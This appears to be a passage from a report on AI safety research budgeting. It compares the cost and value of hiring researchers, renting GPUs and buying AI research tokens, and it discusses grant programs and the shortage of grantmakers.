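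A long queue can form even when a team has enough compute, because people use more of anything that is free to them. If one researcher submits 400 runs where 40 would do, everybody else waits, and the team needs a better experimental plan more than processors. Queues also grow when everyone submits jobs on a Friday afternoon. A short queue can hide a compute shortage if researchers have stopped proposing large experiments because they expect to be turned down.

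The team can look for those missing experiments by listing every one it shelves, with an estimated cost and the reason, such as a lack of processors, people, data, participants or access to a model. This list would miss experiments that went ahead in reduced form, such as with two repeats instead of ten. To catch these too, the team could follow Gelles and colleagues, who asked separately how often researchers had rejected, revised or abandoned a project. They found that 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one.

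People may also give the wrong reason for not running an experiment, because "We didn't have the compute" is easier to write than "we weren't sure it was a good idea." Ideas for large experiments are easy to come up with, so 30 of them on the list may matter less than one project that stopped because the only person who understood it left. It helps to ask which experiment the team would start tomorrow if it had the money, and what result would change its plans. If nobody can answer, the team is probably short of judgment rather than compute.

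Idle machines suggest that a shortage of people, rather than compute, is limiting a team's progress. For example, a team that reserves 16 H100s for a year and uses them 40% of the time pays for about 84,000 unused GPU-hours. At $2.74 an hour, those hours cost about $230,000, which is most of the cost of another nonprofit researcher.

A team whose processors often sit idle may still be short of compute. It may have needed 60 processors in the month before a deadline and almost none in the month after. It may also have the wrong machines, such as eight separate processors when a large model needs all eight connected in one server. The team should therefore check whether it shelved any experiments while machines sat idle. High use proves little by itself, since the processors may be busy repeating a broken experiment.

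Managers can also estimate how much more progress their team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Suppose a manager who spends $800,000 on staff and $200,000 on compute estimates 40% more progress from doubling the researchers and 15% more from doubling the compute. Doubling the staff would then give 5% more progress per additional $100,000, and doubling the compute would give 7.5%. Compute is the better buy, though the manager may well ask for more people because 40% sounds better than 15%.

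Such guesses are too rough to measure σ. In the earlier example with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raised output by 33%, 41% or 46%, depending on σ, and no manager can predict progress that precisely. Managers also have a stake in the answer if they expect it to affect their budget.

A more direct test is to increase a team's compute for a month and see what changes. The nonprofit in the earlier example uses 20,000 GPU-hours a year, so doubling its compute for one month would cost about $4,600 at $2.74 an hour, or $7,500 at Nebius's on-demand price. The lower figure is roughly one week's cost for one of its researchers. Before the month starts, the team should write down which experiments it will run and what it hopes to learn, because it will always find some use for extra processors, even if it doesn't need them.

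A short trial can make extra compute look more or less useful than it is. A team with a backlog may finish six shelved experiments in the first month and have nothing to run in the second, so a permanent increase would be a mistake. Another team might need six weeks to write the code for a larger experiment, and would look as if it had no use for the compute. Extending the trial to three months costs more but catches both problems. Giving the team a contract engineer for a similar sum at another time would show how much it gains from spending the money on labor instead.

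A funder could go further and assign resources at random. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment for AI companies, and suggest AI labor as a cheaper stand-in for extra human researchers. With 20 similar grantees, a funder might give ten of them $20,000 of processor time each and the others $20,000 of research tokens each, for a total of $400,000. Reviewers who don't know which teams got which resource would then judge the results. Tokens are an imperfect substitute for people, so the funder would learn more about routine research labor than about experienced researchers. With only ten teams in each group, the trial would detect only a large difference.

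## Choosing between another hire and more compute

A team lead can often put off deciding whether to hire until there is a real candidate. Finding a researcher takes months, and until someone accepts an offer, the search costs little except staff time. In the meantime, the team can rent processors or buy research tokens and see how much they help.

### The decision in steps

The lead first needs to use the team's records and short trials to find out what is limiting the work. If the limit is access to a model or a lack of study participants, neither another hire nor more compute will help.

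The next step is to price both options over the same period, starting on the day of the decision. Teams tend to think of salaries by the year and processors by the month, which inflates the relative cost of a hire by a factor of 12. Twelve months is long enough to include the time it takes to hire.

Then the lead writes down the specific work each option would add. For compute, this might be "repeat our three main results on a 70-billion-parameter model by June," and for a hire, "start the project on deception that nobody has time to lead." The team can check later whether it did either of these, but it can't check an entry as vague as "more experiments."

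It usually makes sense to try the more reversible option first. That is normally compute, because a team can stop renting processors at the end of the month, but it could also be a contractor. The exception is when a rare candidate is available, such as an experienced researcher who could lead a new line of work. Hiring first then makes more sense, because the team can still rent processors in three months, when the researcher may no longer be available.

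After three months, the lead compares the results with the list. That is long enough to see whether the team used the extra compute, whether any result changed its plans, and whether it has found anyone worth hiring, but too short to judge a new researcher.

### What each option costs in its first year

Suppose a team takes four months to find a researcher and spends 100 hours reading applications and interviewing. The new researcher works at half speed for three months and needs four hours a week from a senior colleague. At a loaded cost of $250,000 a year, the team pays $167,000 for eight months of work in the 12 months after the search begins. Subtracting a month and a half for the slow start and nearly as much for colleagues' time leaves about five months of extra research, at $33,000 a month. In the second year, the cost falls to about $22,000 a month if supervision drops to two hours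 a week.

Extra compute is usable within days, but it needs supervision too. At $2.74 an hour, $300,000 buys about 109,500 GPU-hours, enough for 1,095 runs of 100 hours each. If planning a run and reading its results takes half an hour, the runs require about 550 hours of staff time, worth $68,000 at $125 an hour. A team whose researchers are already overworked may end up with results that nobody has read.

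Hiring and renting compute also commit the team for different lengths of time. A grant of $300,000 pays for a researcher for a little over 14 months, and then the team must find another $250,000 a year or let the person go. A team that rents processors can sign a one-year contract or rent on demand. If the contract costs $2.74 an hour and renting on demand costs $4.50, the contract is cheaper only if the processors are in use more than 61% of the time.

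Compute normally gets cheaper, which is a reason to buy it late. If prices fell by 30% a year, a team that waited six months to buy $300,000 of compute would save about $49,000. But an eight-person team costs $8,000 per working day, so the saving would disappear if the wait held everyone up for more than about six working days. Prices could also rise during the wait, as H100 prices recently have.

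A team can save unspent salary money for later, but not unused hours on a reserved processor. At $2.74 per reserved hour, a team that uses its processors 40% of the time pays $6.85 for each hour it uses. Credits are often worse, because many expire and the team can't exchange them for anything else.

### Eight theorists with $300,000

Consider a team of eight theorists who work like the one in the earlier example. Each needs five days to think of a definition and 20 to test whether it is useful, so the team tests 80 a year. With $5,000 of tokens, AI models can cut the testing to one day. The theorists have little use for more processors. Here is what the other choices would give them in a full year:

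| Use of the $300,000 | Definitions tested |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| A ninth theorist and $50,000 of tokens | 98 |
| Tokens only | 126 |

Tokens come out well ahead of another hire, but only because the table is based on the assumption that every test by a model is as good as one by a theorist. The same money pays for either 60 tests by a model or 300 working days of a ninth theorist. A usable test saves 19 days, and a useless one wastes the day someone spent on it. Tokens are therefore the better purchase if more than 18 of the 60 tests (30%) are usable.

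For $25,000, the team could check this by giving the models five definitions it has already tested by hand and seeing whether the verdicts match. The definitions should be unpublished, because a model's training data may cover published ones. A wrong verdict that nobody notices does more harm than a useless one, so the team should look closely at any definition that the models approved but the theorists had rejected.

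More testing won't help if all 126 definitions come from the same way of thinking. In that case, hiring a ninth theorist, from another field, could be worth more than buying the tokens, even though that option has the lower number in the table.

A sensible plan for the first quarter would be to spend $25,000 on the check and, if the models pass it, $50,000 on tokens for new definitions, while advertising the job. The remaining $225,000 would pay a ninth theorist for nearly 11 months.

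### The same $300,000 for a team with a queue

Now suppose the eight researchers run experiments. They share 16 H100s, which are busy 95% of the time, and each researcher loses an hour a day waiting for a machine. Together they lose 2,000 hours a year, a full year of one researcher's time.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to:

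u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machines are busy. The result is 19 at 95% and about 3.2 at 76%, so a modest increase in capacity removes most of the wait.

The team could rent more H100s at $2.74 an hour, or it could pay an engineer to get more work out of the ones it has by fixing jobs that crash, fitting several small jobs onto one processor and scheduling long runs overnight. Hiring a contractor to do this for six weeks at $150 an hour would cost $36,000. The table is based on the assumption that the team would then get 25% more work out of the same machines.

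| Option | Cost over 12 months | Time machines are busy | Hours lost to waiting per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 95% | 2,000 |
| Ninth researcher | $167,000 | over 100% | no limit |
| Four more H100s | $96,000 | 76% | 330 |
| Eight more H100s | $192,000 | 63% | 180 |
| Contract engineer | $36,000 | 76% | 330 |
| Contract engineer, then ninth researcher | $203,000 | 86% | 700 |

Hiring a ninth researcher straight away is the worst choice. If everyone keeps submitting jobs at the current rate, nine people need 17 processors and the team has 16, so the queue grows until someone stops submitting jobs. The first four extra H100s save about 1,670 hours of waiting, worth $208,000. The next four cost the same and save only 150 hours, worth $19,000.

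The engineer shortens the queue as much as the first four H100s, at just over a third of the price. The 25% improvement is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because the machines are so close to full that an improvement of only 5% would halve the wait. But hiring a permanent engineer at $250,000 a year, with the same 25% improvement, would pay for itself in saved processor time only if the team had about 42 H100s.

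Research tokens could shorten or lengthen this queue, depending on how agents use them. Agents that write code or read logs don't need processors from the team's cluster, but agents that run their own experiments add jobs to the queue, even overnight.

So this team should probably start with the engineer and advertise for a ninth researcher, even though it began with a shortage of compute. That leaves $97,000, almost exactly the price of renting four more H100s for a year. Once the ninth researcher has arrived, the extra GPUs would save about 440 hours of waiting, worth $55,000, so they are worth renting only if the team also has a particular experiment that needs them.

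Real queues are less orderly than this, so after a quarter the team should measure the wait again before it spends the rest.

### How funders pay for compute

A funder often makes this choice on a team's behalf, through the kind of grant it offers.

Grants of cash with optional compute leave most of the decision to the researchers. The Alignment Project has raised £27 million, and if all of it went to the first 60 projects, they would get £450,000 each on average. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101, and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before the final review. That stage is a good time to ask why a team wants only staff or only compute. These grants suit a fund whose projects range from economics to experiments on models, since many of them will need little compute.

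Smaller grants can work the same way. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers cash, compute and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. Applicants can ask for any combination, though the program rarely gives cash alone. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. The institute prefers projects that use compute to automate work over those with large team budgets, so the program suits one or two people who already work with AI agents. A larger team that spent the grant on salary would get less than five months of one researcher's time. Review takes about three months after the deadline, and processor prices can change a good deal in that time.

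Compute credits suit a team whose salaries are already paid. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to people studying the safety of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Its suggested questions include whether safeguards can survive further training meant to remove them, and whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones. The fine-tuning project in the earlier example needed $27,400 of compute, so the full $50,000 would cover that nearly twice over, but none of the $500,000 that the two researcher-years cost.

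Credits also cost a company less to give than their face value in cash, because it pays only what the computing costs to provide, and some recipients may become customers. This is no reason to refuse credits, but it means their supply partly reflects what companies find convenient to give.

Shared clusters offer more because they can come with technical help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gives safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, with a dedicated support team. If an A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, the cluster is worth roughly $2 million a year at $2.74 per H100-hour. It suits professors who have students but no machines. The cluster is also large enough to justify permanent engineering support, which a group with 16 processors can't justify on its own.

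The drawback of a free cluster is that it fills up. The Center for AI Safety restricted new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Its general application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed, and the center explained there that the cluster was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. An independent researcher with a good idea would have to find compute elsewhere.

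The largest offer of compute is Nvidia's donation, valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The company announced it in a news release of October 13, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. Most of the compute will go to the wider research community, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), with part reserved for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Researchers will get access through British cloud companies, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet decided which ones or on what terms.

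Because the pledge is in dollars, the terms determine how much compute it buys. At $2.74 an hour, $50 million a year buys about 18 million H100-hours, or about 2,100 processors running all year. At Amazon's $5.97, it buys fewer than half as many. A pledge in GPU-hours would be clearer, as it would have been for OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

The pledged compute also needs researchers who can use it. If each used 6,700 GPU-hours a year, like those in the nonprofit example, 18 million hours would be enough for about 2,700 people. At the rate a technical fellow at MATS can afford, it would be enough for about 240. Britain may well have 240 researchers who could use that much, but it is unlikely to have 2,700, so the pledge will be most useful if it goes to large experiments or comes with money for staff.

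BOLD already has some of that money. It has £2 million for doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford (2026), and plans to recruit 18 of them and 12 fellows in its first phase. The £2 million comes to about £111,000 per student, or £28,000 a year for four years. Students cost little compared with the processors, but they need supervisors, and neither the £2 million nor the donated compute covers that cost.

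A funder can also tie part of a grant to hiring, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. This suits a new organization with an ambitious plan and no staff, because the funder doesn't have to guess how recruitment will go. The organization may lower its standards to meet a hiring target, but the funder can reduce that risk by letting it spend the money on compute or tokens if it doesn't find good candidates. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) describes a milder version, in which the second half of a grant depends on reaching agreed milestones.

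Funders also have to decide how much compute-heavy work to support outside AI companies. OpenAI, which gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, thinks companies like itself are best placed to do this work. It sees independent groups as especially valuable for conceptual and theoretical work, and for ideas that would still matter if today's methods fail. This view has some merit, since a nonprofit can't outspend OpenAI on processors. But the public also needs people with no stake in a company's products to check its safety claims, and some of those checks are expensive to run.

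### When money grows faster than people

Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If these people direct $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

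Muehlhauser reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than planned, and that it extended one deadline because too few people had applied. Some of its successful grantmakers came straight from university, but it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. Research teams, too, can take on only so many newcomers before they need more supervisors.

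The evidence that good projects are waiting for money is less consistent. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants. But when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised to find so few excellent ones ready to start. Experienced researchers to lead such projects may have been just as scarce.

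Some commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that there was a shortage. One divided a rough figure of 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which seemed a light load. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if funded. Another commenter was angry that organizations complain of a shortage of people while rejecting almost everyone who applies. Organizations can be short of people and still reject almost everyone if most applicants are beginners, but job advertisements could be much clearer about the experience they require.

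Far more money may be coming. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). At $30 million per grantmaker, distributing even a tenth of the $40 billion would take about 130 grantmakers, more than twice Hazell's upper estimate.

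If funding grows this much faster than the number of grantmakers, much of it will probably go unspent or go in larger amounts to groups that funders already know. It may also shift toward compute, whether or not the work needs it. Approving $10 million for processors takes little more of a grantmaker's time than approving $1 million, while spending $10 million on people means finding about 40 of them. If funding grows faster than the number of experienced researchers, it will mostly raise their pay and move them between employers.

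Funders are trying to get more done with the grantmakers they have. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organization behind the forum LessWrong, lets funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants they all want to make. It has completed its first round. Funders don't have to commit money in advance, so joining is easy, but applicants can't be sure how much money will be available.

Spending money on training researchers takes longer to produce results and may help more. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the program that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, and the program's first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway. Even so, few people in 2019 would have guessed that a student-run summer program was a better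 use of $250,000 than a year of one researcher's time.

Funding could also shrink. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funding would be. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Many donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so a crash would cut donations just as grants came up for renewal. Processors would probably get cheaper at the same time, because the companies that rent most of them would need fewer. A team that worries about this should avoid long compute contracts and keep some months of salary in reserve (six months for eight people is $1 million).

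### Does compute need a stricter test than salaries?

Some people think teams spend too readily on compute. In *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one participant asked how large a compute bill could be before it needed a clear explanation of how the experiment would reduce risk. The participant thought a general argument might be enough to justify $10, but $50,000 could do a great deal of good at an effective charity. They had heard of compute bills that matched a high yearly salary within a month, or even days.

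Other participants asked why compute should be singled out, since all the sums mentioned were small compared with a researcher's annual salary. One thought it very unlikely that needing $10,000 of compute would make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth doing, since the people usually cost far more.

The reply is right in principle that a dollar wasted on salaries is as bad as a dollar wasted on compute. If two researchers spend a year on a pointless question and use $10,000 of compute, they waste $510,000, and a strict review of the compute would cover only 2% of it.

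But the part of the original complaint about how teams make decisions is fair. An organization usually considers whether it needs a position before advertising it, while a researcher can start an expensive run without asking anybody. Compute can also use up money much faster. It takes more than five months to spend $111,000 on a researcher, but 512 H100s at $4.50 an hour each would use it up in a weekend.

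A good rule is to apply the same test to any decision above a certain size, say $25,000, whether it is a hire, a contract or a batch of runs, and to set a spending limit on the cluster that nobody can exceed by accident. Reviewing every run would be a mistake, because an hour of a manager's time costs $125, half the price of a $250 run. A hire deserves a longer discussion than compute, since it is harder to reverse.

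One participant would give very little extra charitable money to experiments that depend on compute, because AI companies already do many of them and because experiments on today's models can't address a "sharp left turn," a sudden jump in ability after which earlier safety methods stop working. If that is right, the salaries of the people who run the experiments are wasted too. This is an argument for funding theory instead of experiments, and changing how a team approves its compute would not resolve this more basic objection.

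### Signs of a wrong choice

Idle processors suggest that the team should have hired another researcher, while daily queues suggest that it should have bought more compute. An organization can have both problems if one group reserves processors that another group can't use, and the solution then is to share them.

A bad hire can be harder to notice. The new researcher may be busy all day with work that an agent could do for a few dollars an hour, or may depend so much on one senior colleague that both get less done. A growing pile of reports that nobody reads is a warning sign of wasted spending on research tokens.

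Credits can cause a subtler problem by changing what a team works on. Suppose a team has $50,000 of credits that expire in two months. Two researchers put aside their main project to fine-tune models on a question they had ranked fifth, because the credits only pay for fine-tuning. Their time costs $83,000, which is more than the credits are worth. Before starting, they could have asked whether they would choose the same project with $50,000 in cash.
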